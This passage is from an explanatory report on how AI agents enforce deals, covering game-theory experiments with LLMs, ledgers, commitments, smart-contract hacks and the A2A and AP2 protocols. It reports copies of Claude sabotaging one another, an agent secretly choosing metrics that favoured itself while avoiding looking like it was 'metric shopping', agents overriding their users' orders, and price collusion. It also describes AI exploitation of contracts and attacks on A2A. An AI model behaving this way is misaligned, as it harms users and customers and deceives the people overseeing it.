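| The seller withdraws before the buyer pays | Cancelled |
| The buyer excuses the seller after a flood | Released |

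The agents also need a rule about cancelling, or every seller in trouble would cancel on day four. They might agree that the seller can cancel freely before payment but must return the money and pay a fee afterwards. In the last row of the table, the buyer can release the seller without a host's permission, which addresses the argument about exceptions.

Anyone who has the messages and knows whether the payment and the parcel arrived can work out the state of the commitment. This is true whether the seller's agent is a language model, an older program or a person typing. *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides (Singh, 2018), recommends abandoning fixed lists of message types. The standard meanings of these types rarely fit an application, so developers add further layers of meaning and leave them undocumented. Singh recommends that developers instead define messages for each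 application and base their meaning on commitments.

However, the buyer can deny that the parcel arrived, and outsiders would then disagree about the state of the commitment. Even if everyone agrees that the seller violated the commitment, the buyer has neither its money nor its sensors until somebody acts on that finding.

### Punishment by peers

Traders who learn that a seller has defaulted can refuse to deal with it. A buyer acting alone can deter cheating only if the seller expects more than four further orders from that buyer. If buyers tell each other about defaults, the seller can lose orders from all of them, so five buyers planning one order each are enough.

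For centuries, people who share resources have set and enforced their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a villager could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who exceeded this limit and kept half of the fine. Where farmers took turns using irrigation water, the next farmer was usually waiting nearby, so watching for cheats took almost no extra effort.

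Ostrom found that the lasting systems had clear boundaries, users who could help change the rules, monitors who answered to the users, and low-cost ways to settle disputes. Their penalties started small and rose with repeated or serious offences, which left room for honest mistakes and emergencies. But these communities were also stable. A farmer in Törbel expected to live beside the same neighbours for decades and could not return under a new name, as a software agent often can. The communities also had officials and fines, so they are a precedent for users controlling enforcement, not for relying on promises alone.

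### Who pays for the punishment

An agent that punishes a cheat usually loses something by doing so, while everyone benefits from the cheat's better behaviour. Each agent would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to others. This is called the second-order problem, because the group has to stop agents from free-riding on enforcement as well as on the original task.

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied it by adapting an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006. Seven copies of a language model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so before any sanctions agent *i* earned

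πᵢ = (20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

where cᵢ is the agent's own contribution and N is the size of its group. In the group with sanctions, members then had another 20 tokens to keep or spend. One token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and one spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions. An agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes, so an agent that withholds all 20 gains about 15.4. It takes six punishment tokens to cancel that gain. If one agent pays for all six and the offender contributes fully in the next round, every member receives about 4.6 extra tokens. The punisher is still 1.4 tokens worse off, while the five bystanders each gain 4.6 without paying. The punisher recovers its costs if the offender contributes for a second round, but it would still have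 gained more by letting another agent pay.

The results for people and for five of the nine model set-ups were:

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Close to 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
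| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation and may undermine it. One o1-mini agent explained that it would maximise its payoff by contributing nothing in the group without sanctions, which is correct for a single round.

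Results from the more cooperative models do not show that peer punishment works either. GPT-4o agents nearly always joined the group that could punish, then hardly ever punished anyone. They contributed without being forced to, so the experiment does not show how they would have dealt with a persistent cheat. The o3-mini agents at the high setting used punishment most, relative to rewards, and earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The o3-mini result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

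A group can order its members to punish offenders. In the NPL(s) example, an agent called Bob must apply Alice's fine within two seconds or be removed from the system, but that penalty also needs someone to enforce it. The people of Törbel had a simpler solution, which was to let an official keep half of each fine and so give the official a reason to look for offenders.

### Reputation and the cutting of ties

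Piedrahita and colleagues also gave the agents new identifiers every round and did not let them talk. An agent could punish a free rider but could not warn the others about it or avoid it later. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested RepuNet, a system that lets agents do both, in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*.

Each RepuNet agent keeps a short written opinion of every agent it has met or heard about, with a score from −1 to 1. After a meeting, it updates the opinion, decides whether to keep the other agent as a future partner, and may gossip about it. An agent that hears bad gossip about an existing partner can also end that partnership. The language model makes all these decisions without any fixed formula for reputation.

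Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents, all using the small model GPT-4o mini, through three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, which resembled the sensor sale, one agent proposed how to split the proceeds of an investment and another put in the money. The money doubled, and the first agent then kept or broke its promise. The table gives average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

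| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without recorded reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With RepuNet, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and left the defectors isolated. An agent that punishes a defector by cutting ties loses little if it can take its business elsewhere. But a buyer that boycotts the only seller of a sensor gives up its own $2,000 gain on every order.

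Gossip made little difference in this experiment. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive, so it was a poor source of warnings. Agents could learn about their partners by meeting them again. Ren and colleagues had also told some agents from the start to care about the common good, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed both advantages by using agents that pursued only their own returns and never met the same partner twice. In each round of the main game, a donor could give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The recipient could post a public message about the donor's choice, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The donor became a recipient in the next round, with a different partner.

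Such gossip can sustain cooperation if agents value future payoffs enough. A donor that refuses to help saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round if others hear about it and refuse to help in return. An agent that values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of its present worth should then help if γ*b* is at least *c*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*. For example, if helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5, γ must be at least 0.2. Even then, if everyone expects everyone else to refuse regardless of gossip, refusing remains the best choice. And if the agents know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in it, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start.

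In the open-ended game, all four reasoning models in the experiment refused to help every time without gossip, but helped in 69 to 100 per cent of cases with it. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues therefore dispute the idea that reasoning makes models less cooperative, because these models' cooperation depended on whether a good reputation would benefit them later. This suggests that a market needs a different safeguard for a seller about to close down than for one that hopes to trade for years.

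Public criticism also avoids the second-order problem in this game because posting a message doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, though the same is true of posting a false complaint. Reasoning models mostly criticised donors that refused, while ordinary chat models mainly posted neutral comments.

### A truce and a rigged tournament

Zhu, Ren, Piedrahita and their colleagues all gave their agents a ready-made way to discipline each other. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which agents had to invent one. Three copies of one of Anthropic's Claude models worked on the same server. Each was told to convert a Python program there into a different language, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

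Copies of every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

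These truces are good evidence that agents can make rules quickly, since most runs with the newer models settled within two hours. But in some runs, Mythos agents reached a truce only after one of them had locked the others out and then restored their access, so the truce depended on the restraint of an agent that had already won.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents proposed and held a tournament to decide which language's version performed best. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript handed over the code.

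The losers kept their word even though no outside system forced them to and it meant abandoning their users' orders. Agent-asserted rules need this kind of behaviour. But the tournament was unfair even though the agents followed its rules, because of the measures they chose. The users who had asked for Go and TypeScript also lost a contest they had never agreed to enter. In addition, all three agents were copies of one model, and Anthropic found in other experiments that copies tend to act alike. Agents built by rival firms on different models may find it harder to reach a truce or be less willing to accept defeat.

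Agents can also make and keep rules without a host that harm outsiders, such as their customers. In a separate Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they used it to agree on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

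## The case for a shared ledger that every party checks

Agents that enforce their own rules have to trust each other to follow them, and a host that enforces the rules for them can steal their money. Supporters of a shared ledger hope to avoid both problems. They want rules to take effect whether or not an agent cooperates, and every party to check the result so that no single operator can change it.

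Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, make this argument for language-model agents. They compare six grounds for trusting an agent: credentials from a third party, the agent's own claims, cryptographic proof, a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct, its reputation, and technical limits on what it can do. Reputation alone is weak protection because a message with hidden instructions can turn a reliable agent against its partner during a deal. Hu and Rong therefore want agents to provide cryptographic proof and a deposit before any high-impact action. They find parts of this design in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum ledger.

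The term "trustless", which supporters use for such systems, overstates what they offer. *CoordX Types* uses it narrowly, to mean that no party has to accept a statement because of who made it. The parties still have to choose the rules and the software that applies them, and the checks don't detect bad rules. As Hu and Rong point out, an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.

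### Checking an entry

Ledgers rely on hash functions, which turn any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint, or to recover a hard-to-guess text from its fingerprint.

Suppose the buyer's agent adds the entry "pay $10,000 into the sensor contract". Everyone who keeps a copy of the ledger makes the same checks:

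1. Does the signature match the buyer's public key?
2. Does that key have permission to spend from the account?
3. Does the entry carry the correct fingerprint of the entries before it? If somebody has altered the history, the fingerprints will differ.
4. Does the entry follow the rules? In this case, the account must hold at least $10,000 that the buyer hasn't already spent.

In CoordX, an entry can pass the first two checks but still not count if it breaks the rule for that record. If an entry depends on something that has not arrived, its verdict is "waiting". If it depends on encrypted content that a party cannot open, its verdict for that party is "unverified". Once a party can read everything the rule depends on, that party admits or refuses the entry, and nothing that arrives later can change that verdict.

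To make verdicts this stable, CoordX lets a rule read only what came before an entry, so the rule cannot account for a rival entry made at the same time. A buyer could therefore pay the same $10,000 to two sellers at once, and both payments could pass. The record would then show that the money was spent twice, which is useful evidence against the buyer, but both sellers may have shipped by then. To prevent the second payment, the parties must agree on which payment came first.

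### Why it takes four to tolerate one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic account of this problem. In it, generals must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors.

Suppose three computers, A, B and C, keep the ledger and vote on each payment. A and B are honest, but C is working with the buyer. The buyer sends one payment to A and a conflicting payment to B. A and B must each act on two votes, because a dishonest computer might never send the third. C tells A it supports the first payment and tells B it supports the second. A and B each count two votes, their own and C's, and both payments go through.

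With four computers, each payment needs three votes, so two conflicting payments need six. The three honest computers vote once each and the dishonest one, C, votes twice, which makes five, so at most one of the payments can pass.

The same count works for any number of participants. Let *n* be the total and *f* the largest number that may be dishonest. Each decision has to rest on *n* − *f* votes, since the others may stay silent. Two conflicting decisions need 2(*n* − *f*) votes, while the honest participants can cast *n* − *f* and the dishonest ones 2*f*. Conflicting decisions are therefore impossible only if

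2(*n* − *f*) > (*n* − *f*) + 2*f*

which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*, or at least 3*f* + 1 participants. Working protocols also need further rounds of voting for cases where the honest votes split.

Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages allow a group to tolerate more liars if every message arrives within a known time. Without that time limit, the group needs more than three times as many members as liars, even if messages are signed. A ledger kept by only the buyer, the seller and the carrier would then need a fourth member to safely tolerate one dishonest firm.

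Counting participants also fails if one owner can register a thousand of them, which is called a Sybil attack. Public ledgers defend against this by tying influence to an expensive resource, so an attacker needs a great deal of money instead of many registrations. Bitcoin uses computing power, and Ethereum uses deposits of its currency, ether. A block, or batch of entries, becomes final on Ethereum once the holders of two-thirds of the deposited ether have voted for it.

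### A contract that holds the money

Once the parties agree on the order of entries, a smart contract can hold the buyer's money in escrow until delivery. For the sensor sale, the contract needs only three operations.

| Operation | What the contract checks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The sender is the buyer and the amount is $10,000 | The contract holds the money and the five days begin |
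| Release | The carrier's key has signed a delivery scan within five days | The seller receives $10,000 |
| Refund | Five days have passed without a scan | The buyer receives $10,000 |

The program has no operation that lets the buyer take the money back early or lets the program's author withdraw it. Every computer that keeps the ledger runs the same program on the same entries. If one of them credited the seller before the scan, its copy of the ledger would differ from the others, and the other computers would ignore that copy. The program does not run by itself, so after five days the buyer's agent has to send the entry that triggers the refund.

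If the goods also exist on the ledger, as a digital ticket might, the contract can swap them for the money in one step that either completes or has no effect. This solves the fair-exchange problem, with the record keepers together acting as the third party. The sensors are physical goods in a warehouse, so the contract has to rely on the carrier's scan.

### Rock-paper-scissors without a referee

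Agents sometimes need to keep a choice secret until others have chosen, for example when they submit bids. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case. Suppose the buyer's agent and the seller's agent play it by message, and each stakes $100.

When two agents play rock-paper-scissors by exchanging messages, the one that moves second can win every game using legal moves and genuine signatures. If the buyer's agent moves first, the seller's agent can read "rock" and answer "paper", or read "scissors" and answer "rock". Agreeing to send both moves at noon doesn't help, because the seller's agent can wait for the other message and blame a slow network.

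The buyer's agent could instead send a fingerprint of its move. The seller's agent would then play openly, the buyer's agent would reveal its move, and the seller's agent would check it against the fingerprint. Cryptographers call the fingerprint a commitment because it fixes the move without disclosing it.

But in this game, the seller's agent can work out the move from a plain fingerprint by hashing "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and seeing which result matches. A stronger hash function would not help, because there would still be only three possibilities to try.

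The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the player hashes together with the move. With H as the hash function and *s* as the salt, the commitment is

C = H(move, *s*)

If the salt has 128 random binary digits, the seller's agent would have to search 3 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 10³⁹. At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take about 30 trillion years. The game now runs as follows:

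1. The buyer's agent chooses "rock" and a random salt, and sends C.
2. The seller's agent, which cannot tell what C contains, plays "paper".
3. The buyer's agent sends "rock" and the salt.
4. The seller's agent hashes them, confirms that the result equals C, and wins because paper beats rock.

The buyer's agent could cheat at the third step only by finding a different salt that gave "scissors" the same fingerprint, and nobody knows how to do that. If both players send commitments, each should also include its own name in the hash. Otherwise the second player could copy the first player's commitment, wait for the reveal, copy that too, and force a draw every time.

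The loser can still refuse to finish. After the second step, the buyer's agent knows it has lost, but the seller's agent cannot prove it without the salt. If a contract holds both $100 stakes, the buyer's incentive to reveal depends on what the contract does if the reveal never comes.

| If the buyer's agent never reveals | Buyer's result if it reveals a loss | Buyer's result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
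| The contract holds both stakes forever | −$100 | −$100, and the seller cannot collect |
| The contract returns both stakes | −$100 | $0 |
| After a deadline, the seller gets both stakes | −$100 | −$100 |
| After a deadline, the seller gets both stakes and a further $20 deposit from the buyer | −$100 | −$120 |

If the contract returned the stakes when the buyer didn't reveal, every losing buyer would refuse to reveal and the seller could never win anything. If it held the stakes forever, the buyer's agent could demand $50 in return for revealing. The game therefore needs a deadline and a deposit that the buyer forfeits by missing it, because only forfeiture makes revealing strictly better than staying silent.

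CoordX rules cannot read a clock, so a CoordX game with a deadline has to name a party that signs an entry when time is up, and the players must trust that party's timing. A blockchain can count blocks instead. In either case, an honest agent forfeits its deposit if it crashes or if an opponent delays its reveal past the deadline, so the deadline has to allow for ordinary failures.

Sealed bids work the same way. If suppliers bid in whole dollars between $8,000 and $12,000, there are only 4,001 possible bids, and a rival could try them all in an instant unless the bidders used salts. A supplier that regretted its low price might refuse to reveal it, so the deposit has to be larger than what the supplier would gain by backing out.

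*Mental Poker* (1979) introduced the idea of playing without a dealer. In it, the cryptographers Shamir, Rivest and Adleman asked whether two people could play a fair game of poker by telephone. Their protocol uses locks that the players can remove in any order. Bob locks all 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She picks five for Bob and sends them back for him to unlock. She then picks five for herself, adds her own lock and sends them to Bob, who removes his lock without seeing the cards and returns them for her to unlock. After the game, both players reveal their keys so that each can check the other's play. Researchers soon found that the original locks leaked some information about the cards, and later protocols fixed this.

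### The DAO and the limits of code

A shared ledger enforces a contract's rules just as reliably when they do something its users never intended. This is less of a concern in a game of rock-paper-scissors, where everybody knows what the rules are supposed to do, than in a contract that manages millions of dollars.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2017 report on the fund, investors put in about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The fund's published terms gave the code precedence over any description of it.

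On 17 June 2016, an attacker began to withdraw other investors' money from a fund on Ethereum, where a payment to a contract can run that contract's code. The fund's withdrawal program looked up an investor's balance, sent the money, and only then set the balance to zero. The attacker's contract requested another withdrawal each time it was paid, before the previous one had finished. The balance had not changed yet, so the program paid again. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether this way, nearly a third of the fund.

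The computers that kept the ledger all ran the program, got the same result and accepted the withdrawals. Joint checking worked as designed, because it only tests whether a result follows from the code, not whether the investors wanted it.

The code also happened to lock the stolen ether in a new contract for 27 days. Ethereum's developers used that time to write an update that moved the fund's ether into a refund contract, and most of the network adopted it on 20 July 2016. A minority refused on principle and kept running the old software. Their ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic, and the theft was never reversed there.

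In the end, the software that most participants chose to run determined the final rule. But they intervened for a fund that held about 14 per cent of all ether. Nobody would rewrite a public ledger to recover one $10,000 payment, so for small traders the code is final even when it contains mistakes.

Such mistakes still happen. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading digital currencies, by exploiting the direction in which a contract rounded numbers, according to an account of contract theft by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, published by Anthropic. *Beyond Copying* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security firm SlowMist had recorded 2,277 incidents and about $38.6 billion in losses across all kinds of blockchain system by September 2026.

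### When the oracle is wrong

A contract without errors will still pay out on a false report. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes an attacker who forged a price update for Hydration, a financial network that lends against digital assets. The update made a small amount of collateral appear worth billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed against it. Hydration then paused its network and offered the attacker 10 per cent of the money for returning the rest.

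An attacker can also exploit an accurate oracle by changing the fact it reports. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg bought enough of a thinly traded token to multiply its price. The oracles correctly reported the higher price, and he borrowed about $110 million against his holdings from a platform called Mango Markets. Eisenberg called this a "highly profitable trading strategy" that used the platform as designed. A US jury convicted him of fraud in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025.

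Some facts have no price feed, so people have to judge them. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, sends disputed outcomes to a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters submit salted commitments first and reveal their votes later, so they can't copy each other. Voters in the minority lose a little of their stake.

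In March 2025, token holders used this system to settle a market worth about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. They voted "yes", although the two governments had not signed a deal. Traders who examined the ledger reported that one large holder had cast about five million tokens through three accounts, around a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but refused to refund the losers because it did not consider the vote a market failure.

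The contract paid exactly as the code required, and everyone could check that the votes were genuine and correctly counted, but nobody could check from the ledger whether a deal existed. The penalty for minority votes may even have made the error worse, because a voter who expects a wrong answer to win does better by supporting it. Commitments stop voters from copying one another but don't stop one holder from having more votes than the others. A vote like this is reasonably safe only while corrupting it would cost more than the outcome is worth.

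### Profit from choosing the order

The agreement protocol ensures that everyone accepts the same order of entries, but not that the order is fair. On many ledgers, new entries wait in public view until a block producer puts them in a block. The producer can choose their order, and traders can pay for a better place. Chen and colleagues found that processing order alone could change which simulated agent got a contested space, and on a financial ledger that effect can be worth a lot of money.

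Suppose an exchange contract holds $1,000,000 and 1,000 tokens. Many such contracts set their prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. A trader sends an order to spend $100,000, which would normally buy 90.9 tokens. An attacker who sees the order waiting can place one trade before it and another after it:

| Order of entries | Dollars in the contract afterwards | Tokens in the contract afterwards | Result |
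|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker spends $100,000 | 1,100,000 | 909.1 | Attacker gets 90.9 tokens |
| Trader spends $100,000 | 1,200,000 | 833.3 | Trader gets only 75.8 tokens |
| Attacker sells its 90.9 tokens | 1,081,967 | 924.2 | Attacker gets $118,033 |

Before fees, the attacker makes about $18,000 and the trader gets a sixth fewer tokens. Traders call this a sandwich attack. All three entries have genuine signatures and follow the contract's rules, so no check on a single entry will catch the attack.

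The code leaves part of a trade's outcome to whoever orders the transactions. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented programs that bid against one another for favorable positions in that order. It also warned that the profits could become large enough to tempt block producers to rewrite recent ledger history. A trader can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens that it will accept. Traders could also commit to their orders first and reveal them once the sequence is fixed, but each trade would take longer and need a deposit.

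### Who can change the contract

Because code contains mistakes, many contracts let administrators replace it. An administrator usually needs signatures from several people, which protects against a single thief or lost key. But anyone who controls enough of those signatures has the same powers as a host.

On 1 April 2026, an attacker took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana ledger (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*). The attacker first took over the administrative powers of Drift's Security Council. According to the security company BlockSec, the attacker had obtained signed instructions in advance and saved them for later using a durable nonce, a Solana feature that stops a signed transaction from expiring. Two quick transactions completed the takeover. The attacker then added a worthless asset as collateral, inflated its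 reported price, loosened the withdrawal limits and borrowed the platform's valuable assets. Each step was valid because an administrator had the right to take it.

Later that month, administrators used similar powers to recover stolen money. A thief had attacked another service, KelpDAO, and held about 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how, in a single operation, the council replaced one of the network's contracts, moved the ether out of the thief's control, and restored the original contract. Only Arbitrum's governing body could then release the money. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* values the ether at more than $71 million and reports that law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity.

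Reversing The DAO's loss took a month and the support of most of the Ethereum network. Arbitrum's council froze the KelpDAO money within days. The faster response is much better for victims, but it also means a small group can take ether from an account without its owner's signature. The buyer and seller of the sensors should therefore find out who can replace their escrow contract before they put money in it. They might require a public delay before any change takes effect, so either side can object or withdraw.

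Removing the administrators makes mistakes permanent. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 541 real attacks on smart contracts. Only 153 of the attacked contracts let their owners replace the code.

### AI agents that search for contract bugs

Anyone can read a public contract, whereas outsiders usually can't read the software that a private host runs. Of the attacked contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, 79 per cent had published source code. The rest exposed only machine instructions, which software can partly translate back into source code. An attacker can therefore study a contract for as long as it likes, and AI agents can now do this for little money.

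In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues tested ten models in simulation on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. They looked separately at the 34 attacks that took place after the models' training data ended, to reduce the chance that a model remembered the answer. Three models between them reproduced 19 of these attacks, which would have yielded up to $4.6 million.

The researchers then gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new bugs, worth $3,694 in total. Searching all the contracts with GPT-5, one of the two models, cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so the search barely broke even. But four days after a model found one of these bugs, a real attacker used it.

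Later models did better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 12 attacks that took place after its training data ended. The model reproduced all 12 within eight attempts each, for a total of $35 million in simulated theft. The success rate is a better guide to ability than the amount stolen, which depends heavily on how much money the contracts held.

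Benchmark scores also have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on attacking contracts with known flaws, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026), a contract auditor, reviewed the test and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Agents may also copy published attacks. Peng and colleagues tested for this by changing the conditions for reaching a known flaw, for example by requiring an account to register first, so that the flaw remained but the published attack no longer worked. After these changes, agents that had the published answers succeeded less often at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, by 10.9 percentage points on average. Copying therefore explains part of the scores but not most of them.

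Defenders can use the same models, but repairs are harder than attacks. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the agent with the best attack score, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 43.7 per cent on exploiting flaws and 23.4 per cent on repairing them. A repair had to stop the original attack and still let legitimate transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9 per cent of cases but passed the full test in only 1.1 per cent. Nearly all its repairs therefore broke the contract for honest users or failed in some other way.

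The best time to find a flaw is before anyone puts money in the contract. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* compared AI agents with earlier human audits by Dedaub, a company that sells such audits. On six contracts written in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum, the median AI set-up found 45 per cent of the serious bugs that the auditors had found, up from 23 per cent four months earlier. Across all eight projects in the study, the agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. The sample is small and Mansouri ran each agent only once, but the results suggest that both people and AI agents should check a contract. The bugs that the agents missed were mostly in business logic, accounting and the project's specification, where a reviewer has to know what the contract was meant to do.

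A short escrow contract has fewer places for such bugs than a lending platform, and an attacker would gain only $10,000 from one sale. But firms tend to reuse a contract that works. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 exploited a flaw to take $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many contracts with the same flaw. If a thousand sensor sales used identical escrow contracts, a single bug could expose $10 million, as much as a dishonest host could steal.

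## What today's agent protocols check and what they take on trust

The two firms in the sensor sale could use existing protocols instead of building a host or an escrow contract from scratch. Their agents could talk through A2A, authorise the payment through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and look each other up through ERC-8004, a registry standard on Ethereum. All three protocols use digital signatures, which show who made a statement but not whether it is true. The buyer therefore also needs to know which of the seller's statements someone else has checked.

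### A2A: the agent describes itself

The first stable version of A2A, v1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the A2A specification, agents work together based on "declared capabilities". The buyer's agent fetches the seller's Agent Card from a standard web address, but nothing in this process tests whether the seller can do what the card lists.

The connection has the usual web protections. *A2A Protocol*, a reference page on v1.0, lists encrypted connections and a requirement that the server authenticate every request. Each server applies its own rules about what a caller may do. These checks help the seller keep strangers out but do little to protect the buyer from the seller.

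A seller can also sign its card. Its software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same card always produces the same fingerprint. It then signs the result and states which key it used and where to find it. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the buyer's software fetches the key and checks the signature against the same standard form.

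Signing a card is optional, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that clients "should" verify a signature if there is one. The buyer still has to decide which signers to trust and what to do if a signer withdraws a key. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on card signing and signature checking separately. AG2's *Card Signing* says that someone who tampers with a card could send the buyer's requests to another computer, drop a login requirement, or add skills that the agent lacks. A signature check may not prevent this if the buyer accepts whatever key address comes with the card, because a forger can then replace the card, the signature and the key together.

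Even a card from a known firm can be false, or go out of date without any visible change. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the agent's language model in the signed data. A seller could therefore replace a reliable model with a cheap one and keep a valid card.

### Attacks on A2A's sample agents

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attacked the A2A project's official sample applications for travel, healthcare and finance. They grouped six attacks into two classes.

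"Supply-chain manipulations" exploit how agents find one another. In one test, an agent had to pick the genuine Agent Card from a set that also contained ten altered versions. In another, an agent with a harmless card had hidden functions, a tactic Li and colleagues call "capability cloaking".

"Protocol-logic weaknesses" lie in the handling of tasks and files. An attacker can trap agents in a loop where each asks the next to refine its work, or open many tasks that wait for an answer and never supply it. An attacker can also trick an agent into fetching a file from a private network, or hide a program in a document so that it runs in the user's browser.

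Several of the attacks succeeded every time, though the targets were demonstration programs, and a company with its own defences would probably resist them better. The two classes need different defences. A buyer that trusts only certain signers can reject most fake cards, but checking signatures doesn't stop a cloaked agent, whose owner can sign the misleading card with a genuine key. It also doesn't stop a flood of unfinished tasks, because each one is a valid request.

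Some of A2A's problems are in the specification as well as the samples. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) cites A2ABreak, an analysis of the specification's text that found 11 vulnerabilities. In one, an agent's identity can get lost when a task passes through several agents.

### AP2: who agreed to the payment

AP2 is narrower than A2A and deals with whether a person authorised a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released v0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* still described the protocol's adoption as early pilots.

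Online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy". AP2 replaces the click with a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* states that if a language model handles the shopping, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", so all checks must run in ordinary, predictable code. The user must also consent on a "Trusted Surface", such as a confirmation screen, that no language model operates.

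If the buyer's purchasing manager wants to leave the sensor order to an agent, the sale runs as follows:

1. On the Trusted Surface, the manager approves limits such as "500 temperature sensors, at most $10,000". This creates two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both name the agent's public key, and both should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The seller sends a signed checkout that lists the goods and the price.
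3. The buyer's agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact checkout, each tied to it by a fingerprint.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks that the payment mandates are genuine and that the purchase is within the manager's limits. It then releases the details.
5. The seller makes similar checks on the mandates for the goods. Its payment processor confirms that the payment details are valid for this checkout.
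6. The seller and the processor issue signed receipts.

In the alternative mode, with a person present, the manager sees the final checkout and approves it directly.

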